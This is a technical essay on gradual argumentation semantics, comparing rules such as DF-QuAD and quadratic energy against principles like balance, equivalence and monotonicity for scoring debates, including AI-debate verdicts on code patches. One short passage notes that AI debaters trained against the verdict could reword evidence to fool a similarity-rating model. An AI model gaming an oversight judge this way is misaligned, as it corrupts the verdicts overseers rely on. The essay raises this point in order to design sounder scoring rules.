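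If a program scores a loop-free debate by applying one fixed formula to each argument's base score and the strengths of its direct attackers and supporters, regardless of their order, it satisfies anonymity, independence, directionality, locality and equivalence, so an auditor doesn't have to test these separately. The auditor can check stability by running the formula with no attackers or supporters, and neutrality by adding an attacker or supporter of strength 0. The four rules for attacks and supports pass both checks, because an aggregate of 0 leaves the base score unchanged, and a strength of 0 adds nothing to a sum and multiplies DF-QuAD's product by 1. Alfano and colleagues prove that the two new rules they propose also satisfy these principles.

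Violations of independence are more likely to come from the steps around the scoring rule. For example, if a language model assigns base scores after reading the whole transcript, an unrelated remark about vaccines might change the base score it gives the length check, and so change the verdict on the patch. The system as a whole would then violate independence even though the scoring rule satisfies it.

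Equivalence also makes scores easier to explain. Amgoud proposes that a complete explanation of an argument's strength consist of its base score and its direct attackers. We can leave out attackers of strength 0 because of neutrality, and locality determines which arguments further back could have mattered. If we include supporters, the patch claim's score of 0.68 under DF-QuAD is explained by its base score of 0.5, an attacker at 0.24 and a supporter at 0.6.

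### Where extension semantics fail

Using Dung's extension semantics on graphs with base scores takes some adaptation. The method that Amgoud and colleagues examine deletes every attack whose source has a lower base score than its target and computes extensions on what remains. An argument then gets 1 if it belongs to every extension and 0.5 if it belongs to some but not all. An argument in no extension gets 0 if some extension attacks it and 0.3 otherwise. Their results for the principles in this section are:

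| Principle | Grounded | Stable | Preferred | Complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Independence | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Directionality | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Neutrality | yes | yes | no | no |
| Equivalence | no | no | no | no |
| Stability | no | no | no | no |

A complete extension is a conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. In 2016, Amgoud and Ben-Naim listed complete semantics as violating independence. The later entry, which lists it as satisfying independence, looks right, because the complete extensions of two unconnected graphs are exactly the combinations of one complete extension from each.

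A graph with four arguments is enough to show all four semantics violating equivalence:

```
x (0.9) --attacks--> a (0.5)
y (0.2) --attacks--> b (0.5)
```

The method deletes the attack by y, because y has a lower base score than b. The only extension contains x, y and b, so x and y both get 1. Although a and b have equal base scores and equally strong attackers, a gets 0 and b gets 1. The base scores of x and y therefore affect the strengths of a and b, even though x and y end up equally strong. The method also violates stability on this graph, since y rises from 0.2 to 1 with no support.

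Stable semantics violates independence and directionality on an even smaller graph. Suppose that a has no links and that d attacks itself, as a self-contradictory statement might. A stable extension must attack every argument outside it. It cannot contain d, because d attacks itself, and no other argument attacks d. So there is no stable extension, and every argument gets 0.3. Without d, a would get 1. Deleting only the link from d to itself would also restore a to 1, although no path leads from d to a. In Amgoud and Ben-Naim's version, a self-attacking argument about the weather in Toulouse leaves a debate about whether e-sport is a sport with no stable extension. A debater who was losing under stable semantics could reset every score to 0.3 with one self-contradictory remark.

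Not every violation counts against the semantics. Grounded semantics satisfies equivalence when there are no base scores, but the other three still violate it, and Amgoud and Ben-Naim's example for stable semantics is instructive:

```
a1 <--> a2 --> a <-- a3 <--> a4

b1 <--> b2      b1 --> b      b2 --> b
```

Under stable semantics, the attackers of a (a2 and a3) and the attackers of b (b1 and b2) all get 0.5. Equivalence therefore requires a and b to tie, but a gets 0.5 and b gets 0. Suppose b is the claim that a suspect was at home at nine, b1 that she was at the office, and b2 that she was at the gym. The two attackers contradict each other, but every stable extension contains one of them, and either one makes b false. a2 and a3 can both be false, in which case a is accepted. If the suspect was in one of those two places, stable semantics is right to give a and b different scores, which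 a rule that satisfies equivalence cannot do.

### Two objections, one piece of evidence

In the alibi case, the two attackers together weaken the claim more than their separate strengths suggest, but attackers in a debate much more often weaken it less. Suppose that two reviewers object to the patch, each with an argument of strength 0.6. One says that the server crashed on Tuesday after a trial of the patch, and the other says that Tuesday's error log shows a fault in the patched function. Both objections rest on the same crash. If the second were replaced with an unrelated objection of the same strength, such as that the patch fails a security scan, Equivalence would require the claim's score to stay the same.

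If the claim has a base score of 0.5 and no other replies, DF-QuAD gives it a score of 0.08 in both cases, compared with 0.2 for one objection alone. DF-QuAD combines attackers' strengths like the probabilities of independent events, which may be reasonable for the security scan. But if the two reports of the crash are either both right or both wrong, the probability that at least one is right is still 0.6, and the claim's score should stay at 0.2.

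Recording the crash as a separate argument that supports both objections helps only a little. Anyone who refutes that argument then weakens both objections, but unless someone does, the rule still counts both in full.

Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues took up this problem in 2018 in *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments*. They accept that repetition can persuade people, but think a good evaluation method should not reward it. One of their motives is to protect online debates from sockpuppets, users who repeat an argument under false identities. Exact copies are easy to merge before scoring, but partial overlaps are harder, as their example from the debating site Arguman shows. In a debate about immortality, one objection is that nobody has ever lived to 150, so we should not expect to without dramatic medical discoveries. Another is that everyone in history has died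 except the comparatively few now alive, so the chance of immortality keeps shrinking. The two overlap heavily, but the reply that a chance approaching zero is still not zero clearly answers only the second, and merging them would make it count against both.

The 2018 paper instead changes the weighted h-categoriser so that overlapping attackers count for less. In the Arguman debate, the claim has base score 1 and three attackers, a, b and c, with strengths 1, 0.75 and 0.33. The paper assumes similarities of 0.9 between a and c, 0.5 between a and b, and 0.1 between b and c.

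| Rule | Treatment of the attackers | Strength of the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted h-categoriser | adds up all three strengths | 0.324 |
| Readjustment | averages each attacker with each of the others, and discounts the result by their similarity | 0.394 |
| Grouping | averages within groups of similar attackers, at each level of similarity in turn | 0.406 |
| Extended | goes from strongest to weakest and counts only what each attacker adds | 0.416 |

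The extended rule counts a in full, half of b and 9% of c, so the penalty is 1 + 0.375 + 0.03 = 1.405 and the claim gets 1 / (1 + 1.405), or about 0.416. If no attackers overlap, all four rules give the same score.

### What the adjusted rules give up

The adjusted rules have to give up equivalence. Their central principle, sensitivity to similarity, requires that if two arguments have equal base scores and equally strong attackers, the one whose attackers are more alike ends up stronger, whereas equivalence requires the two to tie. *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity* (Amgoud and David, 2021) adds a third step, an adjustment function n that reduces the attackers' strengths before g combines them. This conflicts with equivalence because n takes as input the arguments themselves, not only their strengths.

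They illustrate this with three attackers of strength 1 that all argue for lower taxes. One promises better living standards, another a better quality of life, and the third better healthcare and social justice. The first two count as identical, and the third overlaps with both to a degree α. The target starts with strength 1, and the h-categoriser reduces it to 1/4. Dropping one of the identical attackers and counting only the new part of the third gives 1 / (3 − α) instead, or 0.4 if α is one half.

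Two of the 2018 rules, readjustment and grouping, also violate monotony, the principle that an extra attacker never helps its target. Suppose the claim starts at 1 and has one attacker of strength 1, which reduces the claim's strength to 0.5. If somebody adds a copy of the attacker with strength 0.15, both rules average the copies, and the claim rises to 0.63. Amgoud and colleagues consider this acceptable when base scores are subjective, such as votes, because each copy is then another estimate of the same argument's quality. When base scores measure the credibility of sources, they prefer to use the most credible source. Averaging is dangerous in an adversarial debate because the claim's defender could weaken the best objection by posting a feeble version of it.

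Whether this happens depends on where the rule removes the overlap. Amgoud and David distinguish rules that remove it from the weaker attacker, from the stronger one, and from both. In the example, removing it from the weaker attacker leaves the claim at 0.5, as the extended rule does, while removing it from the stronger one would raise the claim to 0.87. Their version of monotony does not rule out this increase, because it covers only new attackers that are unlike the existing ones.

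Amgoud and David found that readjustment also violates neutrality, the principle that an attacker of strength 0 should change nothing. Suppose that two identical attackers of strength 1 have lowered a claim from 1 to 0.5. Adding an unrelated attacker of strength 0 lowers the claim further, to 0.4, because readjustment averages it with the other two.

The extended rule avoids these problems but needs more information than the others. It requires the similarity between each attacker and sets of other attackers, because pairwise comparisons can miss an overlap. The 2018 paper describes two groups of three arguments in which every pair shares exactly one premise and the conclusion. One group uses six premises in total and the other uses seven. The group with seven should do more damage, but the pairwise similarities are the same in both groups.

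These rules compare only the direct attackers of the same argument. They do not adjust supporters, so a debater could still pad the case for a claim with restatements. They also can only reduce the combined attack, so they do not help with the alibi case. Amgoud argues in *Evaluation of Analogical Arguments by Choquet Integral* that rules for arguments from analogy should allow for both redundancy and synergy between attackers, and between supporters.

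Somebody must also supply the similarities. The 2018 paper warns that this is hard for text, because a very small change in wording can change the meaning considerably. In a debate between AI systems, another model would probably have to supply them, and debaters trained against the verdict could learn to reword the same piece of evidence so that the model rates the versions as different.

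## Balance between attackers and supporters

A rule could satisfy every principle described so far and still let attacks strengthen their targets. Balance is the principle that fixes the direction. Baroni, Rago and Toni (2018), in *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?*, introduced it as one of two principles that together imply 29 properties from earlier papers, and Baroni, Rago and Toni (2019), in *From fine-grained properties to broad principles for gradual argumentation*, kept it in that role. It has three conditions:

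1. If an argument's attackers and supporters are equally strong, its strength equals its base score.
2. If the attackers are stronger, its strength is not above its base score.
3. If the supporters are stronger, its strength is not below its base score.

### Comparing the two sides

The attackers are at least as strong as the supporters if we can pair every supporter with a different attacker of equal or greater strength. The two sides are equal if we can also pair every attacker with a different supporter in this way, and otherwise the attackers are stronger. The easiest way to check is to sort each side from strongest to weakest and compare the lists place by place. Attackers of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 are stronger than supporters of 0.7 and 0.4, because 0.8 exceeds 0.7, 0.5 exceeds 0.4, and one attacker is left over.

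Baroni and colleagues leave two choices open. One is whether to count arguments of strength 0. Suppose a claim has no supporters and one attacker, which has strength 0. If the attacker counts, the attacking side is stronger than the empty supporting side, and a strict version of condition 2 requires the claim to lose strength. If it doesn't count, both sides are empty and the claim keeps its base score. Neutrality requires the claim to keep its base score, so anyone who wants neutrality should leave out arguments of strength 0.

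The other choice is how strict to make the inequalities in conditions 2 and 3. A rule that ignored every reply and returned the base score would satisfy them as worded above. Requiring a strict change in every case is too strong, because an argument with base score 0 cannot fall. (Baroni and colleagues state that the weighted h-categoriser satisfies even this version, but it leaves an argument with base score 0 at 0 whatever attacks it.) The useful version, which "strict inequalities" refers to below, requires a strict change unless the argument is already at the end of the scale towards which the replies push it.

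QuAD violates Condition 1. If an argument has a base score of 0.2, an attacker of strength 0.8 and a supporter of strength 0.8, its strength would be 0.04 with the attacker alone and 0.84 with the supporter alone. QuAD averages these two results, which raises the argument's strength from 0.2 to 0.44. In general, one attacker and one supporter of equal strength p move an argument a fraction p of the way from its base score to 0.5.

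One could defend this on the grounds that good arguments on both sides of a claim should perhaps make us unsure of it, whatever we thought at first. This defense is reasonable if the base score is a first impression that the debate is supposed to replace. But if the base score sums up evidence that the debate does not repeat, equally strong new evidence on each side should leave the score unchanged. A debate verdict that starts from a considered prior therefore needs condition 1, though the case for the condition is weaker when the verdict starts from a language model's quick rating.

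*On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) calls condition 1 "individual balance", because the condition compares an argument with its own base score, and uses "relative balance" for equivalence, which compares two arguments with each other.

### When neither side is stronger

Many pairs of sides cannot be compared. Suppose a claim has one attacker of strength 0.9 and two supporters of strength 0.3 each. The attacking side is not at least as strong as the supporting side, because it has only one attacker to pair with the two supporters. The supporting side is not at least as strong either, because it has no supporter of strength 0.9 or more to pair with the attacker. None of the three conditions applies, so a rule may raise the claim's strength, lower it or leave it unchanged.

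The employment debate is a case of this kind, with an attacker of strength 0.9 against supporters of 0.1 and 0.2. The variant with two supporters of 0.5 is another. There, DF-QuAD lowers the claim's strength while the rules that sum strengths raise it, and both results are consistent with Balance.

Such cases become more common as debates grow. Suppose there are n attackers and n supporters, and all their strengths are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The attackers win the comparison if, counting down from the strongest argument, the supporters never outnumber them. This happens with probability 1/(n + 1), and the supporters win with the same probability, so the probability that the sides are comparable is 2/(n + 1). The sides are therefore comparable in two cases in three with two arguments on each side, one in three with five, and fewer than one in five with ten.

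When each side has one argument, the comparison is always possible, but it may not determine the verdict. In the patch debate, all four rules for attacks and supports satisfy balance but give different verdicts because they score the attacker differently.

Baroni and colleagues also define strict balance, which adds two converses:

4. If an argument's strength is below its base score, its attackers are stronger than its supporters.
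5. If its strength is above its base score, its supporters are stronger than its attackers.

Together, conditions 4 and 5 decide every incomparable case. In the example with one attacker of 0.9 and two supporters of 0.3, neither side is stronger. The claim therefore cannot end below its base score, which under condition 4 would mean the attackers were stronger, or above it, which under condition 5 would mean the supporters were. Strict balance thus requires the claim to keep its base score.

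None of the four rules does this. With a base score of 0.5, quadratic energy gives the claim 0.46, the Euler-based rule 0.45, the MLP-based rule 0.43 and DF-QuAD 0.31. Baroni and colleagues report the same kind of failure for two rules from 2008, one of which adds strengths while the other uses only the strongest argument on each side. Both satisfy balance but not strict balance.

The rules should not satisfy strict balance, because it would let a debater cancel one excellent objection with two nearly worthless remarks. Two supporters of strength 0.001 would cancel an attacker of 0.9, since two arguments cannot be paired with one. With strict inequalities, a single supporter of 0.001 would leave the claim below its base score, and adding a second would bring it back to that score. Under DF-QuAD, the two supporters raise the claim only from 0.050 to 0.051.

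This problem cannot arise in a graph with only attacks, because the supporting side is always empty and every comparison succeeds. Condition 4 then requires only that an argument that has lost strength have an attacker, which is why Baroni and colleagues can prove strict balance for the weighted h-categoriser and the max-based rule. Their proof is no reason to look for strict balance in a rule that also accepts supports.

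### Weakening, strengthening and DF-QuAD's cancellation

Most papers on graphs with supports use the names weakening and strengthening. Weakening requires an argument's strength to fall below its base score when its attackers are stronger than its supporters, and strengthening requires it to rise above its base score when its supporters are stronger. If we ignore arguments of strength 0, these are conditions 2 and 3 with strict inequalities.

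DF-QuAD violates both. In an example from Alfano and colleagues, a claim with base score 1 has two attackers and one supporter, all of strength 1. The combined attack is 1 − 0 × 0 = 1 and the combined support is 1 − 0 = 1. Because these are equal, the claim keeps its base score, even though it has more attackers than supporters. A hundred attackers of strength 1 would also combine to 1. With only one attacker, the claim's strength would fall to 0, so adding a second attacker and a supporter raises it back to 1.

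The exact failure occurs only when both sides contain an argument of strength 1, but an extra attacker already makes little difference when strengths are close to 1. With two attackers and one supporter, all of strength p, DF-QuAD's combined attack is 2p − p² and its combined support is p. The difference is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks to 0 as p approaches 1. The claim's initial strength in the table is 0.5.

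| Strength of all three replies | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.455 | 0.276 |
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.253 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Capping base scores at 0.99 therefore restores weakening formally but changes almost nothing in practice. This matters when a language model supplies the base scores, because an unanswered argument keeps its base score. If the model rates most competent arguments at 0.9 or above, a surplus of attackers will barely affect the result under DF-QuAD once the other side has one strong supporter.

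Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, attributes the problem to saturation. Once one attacker has strength 1, further attackers cannot add to the combined attack. He suggests adding the strengths and capping the total at 1. This helps only if the cap is applied after subtracting attack from support. Capping each side separately gives 1 − 1 = 0 again, while subtracting first gives −1, so the claim's strength falls.

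Rapberger and colleagues list DF-QuAD's two component functions as balanced, while Alfano and colleagues mark DF-QuAD as failing weakening and strengthening. Both are right, because DF-QuAD never moves an argument's strength in the wrong direction, which satisfies the version with weak inequalities but not the strict version.

Rules that compare only the strongest argument on each side have a similar defect. Suppose a claim has one attacker of strength 0.5 and two supporters of strengths 0.5 and 0.3. The supporters are stronger together, but the two maxima are equal, so the claim's strength does not change. In *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, Mossakowski and Neuhaus say that all 25 of their combinations satisfy strengthening, but the ten that compare only maxima do not.

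Quadratic energy always satisfies weakening and strengthening, while the Euler-based and MLP-based rules satisfy them except at the ends of the scale. Alfano and colleagues point out that both of these rules leave a claim with base score 1 at 1 even when an attacker of strength 1 goes unanswered. Their table still lists both rules as satisfying weakening, which is correct only if arguments at the ends of the scale are exempt, as in Mossakowski and Neuhaus's version of the principle. Keeping the claim's base score away from 0 and 1 avoids the issue.

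### Cancelling matched pairs

Rules that add strengths also satisfy a property Mossakowski and Neuhaus call Franklin, under which an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel, so deleting both changes nothing. Condition 1 is weaker because it applies only when the two sides match completely. DF-QuAD doesn't satisfy Franklin, because adding an attacker and a supporter that each have strength p multiplies its aggregate by 1 − p, which moves the claim's strength back towards its base score.

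Alfano and colleagues think that a claim's final strength should stay closer to its base score when attack and support are nearly balanced. Under quadratic energy, a claim with base score 1 ends at 0.2 whether it has two attackers of strength 1 and no supporters, or 102 such attackers and 100 such supporters. One of their rules keeps quadratic energy's influence function but shrinks the aggregate when the difference between attack and support is small relative to their sum. For the same claim, this rule gives 0.2 with two attackers and no supporters, and 0.9 with seven attackers and five supporters.

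The better behaviour depends on what the replies are. If each is an independent piece of evidence, the 100 matched pairs cancel out and the two left over should count in full. If the replies are more like a sample of opinions, 102 against 100 is close to a tie. The first description fits a debate about whether a patch is safe, provided that the arguments are independent.

### Duality

Balance does not require an attack to do as much damage as an equally strong support does good. That is the subject of duality, which Potyka defines for modular rules by two conditions. Swapping attackers and supporters must reverse the sign of the aggregate, and a given aggregate must leave an argument with base score τ as far from 0 as the opposite aggregate leaves an argument with base score 1 − τ from 1. It follows that mirror-image arguments get mirror-image scores:

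```
If   τ(y) = 1 − τ(x),
     y's supporters have the same strengths as x's attackers,
     and y's attackers have the same strengths as x's supporters,
then σ(y) = 1 − σ(x).
```

For example, DF-QuAD lowers an argument from 0.7 to 0.28 if its only reply is an attacker of strength 0.6, and raises one from 0.3 to 0.72 if its only reply is a supporter of the same strength, a change of 0.42 in each case. Quadratic energy and the MLP-based rule also satisfy duality. The MLP-based rule multiplies one argument's odds by a factor and divides the other's by the same factor, so if the two odds are reciprocals at the start, they remain reciprocals.

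Duality and equivalence together imply part of balance. Suppose an argument has a base score of 0.5 and equally strong attackers and supporters. Its mirror image, which swaps the attackers with the supporters and subtracts the base score from 1, has the same inputs. The two strengths are therefore equal by equivalence and add up to 1 by duality, so both are 0.5.

The Euler-based rule violates duality. Its aggregation function is symmetric, but its influence function is not, as a claim with base score 0.5 shows:

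| Size of the aggregate | Score after net attack | Loss | Score after net support | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| no limit | approaches 0.25 | 0.25 | approaches 1 | 0.50 |

Here support has more effect than attack, but the direction of the bias depends on the base score. Potyka's own table includes a case where attack has more effect, lowering one argument from 0.20 to 0.15 while the mirror-image support raises another only from 0.80 to 0.84. The slope of the formula at an aggregate of 0 explains this. For small aggregates, the effect of an attack on an argument with base score τ and the effect of the mirror-image support are in the ratio 1/(1 + τ) to 1/(2 − τ). The attack's effect is therefore larger when τ is below 0.5 and smaller when it is above. It is hard to think of a view about evidence that would justify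 this pattern.

### Should a refutation count for more?

The best reason to want duality in a debate verdict is that the result should not depend on whether the question is put positively or negatively. Suppose the claim "the patch is safe" has a base score of 0.6 and its only objection has strength 0.65. The Euler-based rule gives the claim 0.51. The opposite claim, "the patch is unsafe", has a base score of 0.4 and is supported by the same argument, and the Euler-based rule gives it 0.52. A team that accepts claims scoring above one half would therefore accept both. The MLP-based rule gives 0.44 and 0.56, so the team would accept only the second claim.

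This case for duality assumes that base scores behave like probabilities, so that the scores of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Vote-based scores may not, since a new claim and its negation can both start at 0. The case also assumes that whatever counts against a claim counts equally for its negation, which is false when an objection only removes a reason for the claim. For example, "The tests never call this function" undermines the argument that a patch is safe because the tests pass, but it is hardly evidence that the patch is dangerous. Recording this objection as an attack on the supporting argument, rather than on the claim itself, avoids the problem for duality.

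There is a serious argument against treating attack and support alike. One crashing input refutes the claim that no input crashes a function, but a thousand harmless inputs do not prove it. If claims in a debate are often general, equal treatment seems to give confirming examples too much credit.

The negation, that some input crashes the function, is proved by one example and is not refuted by a thousand failed searches. A rule that gave every attack extra weight would handle the original claim better and its negation worse. The asymmetry comes from the logical form of the claim and should be reflected in the strengths of the particular arguments, with a strength close to 1 for the crashing input and a very low one for each harmless input. Duality then gives the negation the correct treatment too. This requires an evaluator who notices the difference, and a rule under which a thousand very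 weak supporters do not add up to a proof.

Merging a dangerous patch may do far more harm than delaying a safe one, but requiring a score of 0.8 instead of 0.5 before merging is a better remedy than favouring attacks, because it leaves the score usable for other decisions. Irving and colleagues' premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie concerns how easily an honest debater can find a strong attack, so it gives no reason to count an attack of strength 0.6 for more than an equally strong support.

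## Monotonicity in base score, attackers and supporters

Balance compares an argument's strength only with its own base score, so a balanced rule could lower a claim by 0.3 for a weak objection and by 0.1 for a strong one. Monotonicity rules this out by requiring that one argument be at least as strong as another if its base score is at least as high, its supporters are at least as strong, and its attackers are no stronger. Some papers call it monotony, and Rapberger and colleagues call it relative monotonicity.

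### The shaping triple

Baroni and colleagues define monotonicity using what they call an argument's shaping triple, which consists of its base score, its supporters and its attackers. They compare supporters with supporters, and attackers with attackers, by the same pairing method that balance uses. The triple of y is at least as boosting as the triple of x if all three of these hold:

```
τ(y) ≥ τ(x)
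y's supporters are at least as strong as x's supporters
x's attackers are at least as strong as y's attackers
```

A rule is monotonic if σ(y) ≥ σ(x) whenever y's triple is at least as boosting as x's. It is strictly monotonic if also σ(y) > σ(x) whenever y's triple is at least as boosting as x's but x's is not at least as boosting as y's. Monotonicity implies equivalence, because if two triples match, each is at least as boosting as the other, so the strengths must be equal. It also implies neutrality if the comparison leaves out arguments of strength 0.

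The definition compares two arguments in one graph, but it also covers changes over time. We can compare a claim before and after a change by putting both versions of the debate side by side as unconnected parts of one graph. This changes no strengths if the rule satisfies anonymity and independence. In the patch debate, raising the supporter s from 0.6 to 0.7 must not lower the claim's strength, and DF-QuAD raises it from 0.68 to 0.73. Raising r, which attacks the objection a, from 0.7 to 0.8 must not raise the strength of a, and so must not lower the claim's. With s still at 0.6, DF-QuAD raises the claim's strength from 0.68 to 0.72.

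Monotonicity does not determine whether a claim gets stronger or weaker when the changes point in opposite directions. If a claim's base score rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and it also gains an attacker, neither triple is at least as boosting as the other, so the claim's strength may rise or fall.

Strict monotonicity needs an exception at the ends of the scale. An argument with strength 0 cannot get weaker when its attackers get stronger. Baroni and colleagues remark that full strictness and reaching the extreme values are "somehow incompatible". Below, "strict" allows two arguments to tie at 0 or at 1.

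### Counting, reinforcement and proportionality

Amgoud and colleagues defined three narrower principles for graphs with attacks only. Each requires that changing one thing about an argument make a strict difference in its strength.

- Counting: if a and b have the same base score, b has all of a's attackers plus one more living attacker, and a's strength is above 0, then b is weaker than a.
- Reinforcement: if a and b have the same base score and the same attackers, except that a has x where b has the stronger y, then b is weaker than a, unless both are at 0.
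- Proportionality: if a and b have the same attackers and a has the higher base score, then a is stronger than b, unless both are at 0. (Amgoud's 2025 paper calls this strong proportionality.)

The max-based rule uses only the strongest attacker, so it violates both counting and reinforcement. If a claim has attackers of strength 0.9 and 0.3, raising the weaker one to 0.8 does not change the claim's strength. The trust-based rule, which takes the smaller of an argument's base score and 1 minus the strength of its strongest attacker, violates proportionality. Two arguments with base scores of 0.9 and 0.7 both end at 0.5 if their only attacker has strength 0.5.

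Counting follows from reinforcement for any rule that also satisfies independence, directionality, stability and neutrality, as Amgoud and colleagues state. The idea is that a new attacker is like an old one whose strength has risen from 0. Suppose b has a's attackers plus an attacker y with strength above 0. Add an argument x with base score 0 and no attackers, so that its strength is 0 by stability. Then add a′, a copy of a with the same base score and attackers, plus the attacker x. Independence and directionality ensure that these additions change no existing strength. By neutrality, a′ is as strong as a. The arguments a′ and b have the same attackers, except that a′ has x where b has the stronger y. By reinforcement, b is weaker than a′, and therefore weaker than a.

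An auditor who has established reinforcement and the four basic principles therefore does not need to check the counting principle. Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove a similar result for graphs with supports.

### From 29 properties to two principles

Before 2018, each paper tended to state its own properties for its own kind of graph, such as graphs with only attacks, only supports, or no base scores. Baroni and colleagues collected 29 of these properties and grouped them by shared idea.

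| Group | Idea | Published examples | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Without attackers or supporters, an argument keeps its base score. | maximality, minimality | balance |
| 2 | With attackers and no supporters, it loses strength. | weakening (attacks only) | balance |
| 3 | With supporters and no attackers, it gains strength. | strengthening (supports only) | balance |
| 4 | If it has lost strength, it has an attacker. | weakening soundness | balance |
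| 5 | If it has gained strength, it has a supporter. | strengthening soundness | balance |
| 6 | Equal triples give equal strengths. | equivalence, neutrality | monotonicity |
| 7 | A larger set of attackers gives a lower strength. | counting, void precedence | monotonicity |
| 8 | A larger set of supporters gives a higher strength. | counting for supports | monotonicity |
| 9 | A higher base score gives a higher strength. | proportionality | monotonicity |
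| 10 | Stronger attackers give a lower strength. | reinforcement, strict counter-transitivity | monotonicity |
| 11 | Stronger supporters give a higher strength. | reinforcement for supports | monotonicity |

Twenty-five of the 29 properties follow from a single group, and the other four need two groups together. One of the four is the version of monotony for attacks only, by which an argument whose attackers include all of another's is never the stronger of the two. It combines groups 6 and 7. (For two of the others, which concern attackers, the paper cites groups 6 and 11. Group 11 is about supporters, so this must be a misprint for group 10.)

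The 2018 paper omits its proofs for lack of space, but they are short. One example is the proof of weakening for attacks only, the principle that an argument with a positive base score, a living attacker and no supporters ends below its base score. Since there are no supporters, every supporter is trivially paired with an attacker, and the living attacker is left unpaired. The attackers are therefore stronger than the supporters, so condition 2 of balance, with strict inequalities, requires the argument to lose strength. The exception for arguments already at 0 does not apply, since the base score is positive.

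Counting follows from strict monotonicity in much the same way. Let a and b have equal base scores and no supporters, and let b have all of a's attackers plus another living attacker, y. Pairing each of a's attackers with itself shows that b's attackers are at least as strong as a's, so a's triple is at least as boosting as b's. The converse fails because it would require pairing each of b's living attackers with a different living attacker of a, and b has one more than a does. So a's triple is strictly more boosting, and a must be stronger than b unless the two tie at 0 or 1. They cannot tie at 0, because counting assumes that a is above 0. A tie at 1 would mean that b has lost no strength to y, which the weakening result just derived rules out.

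For groups 4 and 5, Baroni and colleagues assume strict balance, the version with the two converse conditions, but ordinary balance is enough. If an argument has no attackers and no supporters, the two sides are equal and it keeps its base score. If it has only supporters, they are the stronger side, so its strength is not below its base score. An argument whose strength is below its base score must therefore have an attacker. The same reasoning with the sides exchanged gives group 5, so all 29 properties can be derived without strict balance.

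The two principles also require more than the 29 properties. QuAD satisfies groups 1 to 5 because it never moves an argument's score in the wrong direction when only one side has replied. It violates balance only when both sides have replied, and none of the five groups covers that case.

However, the 29 principles do not include anonymity, independence, directionality, duality, resilience, or the principles for comparing many weak attackers with one strong attacker, so the reduction does not cover these. A rule that is balanced and monotonic could still violate any of them.

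Whether there are two principles also depends on how we count them. Rago's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Gradual evaluation in argumentation frameworks*, presents the same reduction with four principles, presumably because it counts the strict forms separately. Each principle also has two settings, which determine whether arguments of strength 0 count and which inequalities are strict. Many combinations of group and settings had no counterpart in the literature, and the 2018 paper spells out four of the missing properties.

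How a rule treats arguments of strength 0 can change a score considerably. The original card-based rule by Amgoud and colleagues counts only attackers with a positive base score, but Baroni and colleagues print the formula with all attackers counted. If a claim has base score 0.5 and its only attacker has strength 0, the original leaves the claim at 0.5, while the reprinted formula lowers it to 0.25. A program that uses the reprinted formula would therefore violate neutrality.

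### Why the tables disagree about DF-QuAD

Four papers list the properties of DF-QuAD, the rule that recent systems built on language models use most often. They disagree, mostly because of the settings for strictness.

| Source | Graphs | What it lists for DF-QuAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amgoud and colleagues, 2017 | attacks only | satisfies weakening, counting, reinforcement and proportionality |
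| Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2018 | attacks and supports | satisfies monotony and reinforcement; violates the strict forms of both, and weakening and strengthening |
| Alfano and colleagues, 2026 | attacks and supports | violates monotony, reinforcement, weakening and strengthening |
| Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground* | attacks and supports | satisfies monotonicity; violates strict monotonicity |

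The 2017 entry is correct because it covers only graphs without supports. In these graphs, DF-QuAD multiplies the base score by 1 − σ(b) for each attacker b, so each additional attacker with strength above 0 lowers the result. The one exception is a target that an attacker of strength 1 has already reduced to 0, and the definition of counting exempts targets with strength 0.

Once a graph contains supports, a claim can stay above 0 even though its combined attack has reached the maximum of 1. The exemption then no longer applies, but DF-QuAD still ignores further attackers:

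```
a₁ (1.0) --attacks--> c (0.5) <--supports-- s (0.4)
a₂ (0.9) --attacks--> c          (added later)
```

Without a₂, the combined attack is 1 and the support is 0.4, so the aggregate is −0.6 and c has strength 0.2. With a₂, the combined attack is 1 − 0 × 0.1, which is still 1, so c stays at 0.2. Under quadratic energy, adding a₂ lowers c's strength from 0.37 to 0.15.

DF-QuAD is still monotonic, because a claim's strength never rises when an attacker gets stronger or falls when a supporter does. Raising the base score always raises the claim's strength, unless that strength is at 0 or 1. The strict principles DF-QuAD violates are therefore the ones about attackers and supporters. Amgoud and Ben-Naim report this, as do Cavatorta and Rago.

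The table by Alfano and colleagues does not match the definitions printed with it. They define monotony as requiring one argument's strength to be "equal to or greater than" the other's, which DF-QuAD satisfies, and they describe reinforcement as a variant of the same condition. The table marks DF-QuAD as failing both principles, which is correct only if both are strict. A reader who relied on the table might reject DF-QuAD for letting an attack strengthen its target, which it never does.

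Amgoud and Ben-Naim's table also seems to contain an error in its separate column for DF-QuAD on graphs where every base score is below 1, which lists strict reinforcement as violated. If such a graph has no loops, no strength can reach 1, so the factors 1 − σ(b) are all positive. Making any attacker stronger therefore increases the combined attack and lowers the claim's strength, provided that the claim's base score is above 0, as strict reinforcement assumes.

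This correction has little practical value. If a₁ had strength 0.99 instead of 1, adding a₂ would lower c's strength from 0.205 to 0.2005. Strict monotonicity is satisfied by a difference of any size, so an auditor should also measure the difference on typical graphs.

Alfano and colleagues correctly list their own two rules as monotonic, but one of their supporting propositions is false. According to that proposition, a larger difference between total support and total attack never gives a smaller aggregate, so equal differences would give equal aggregates. But in their own example, where all strengths are 1, two attackers alone and seven attackers against five supporters both give a difference of −2, while the aggregates are −2 and −1/3.

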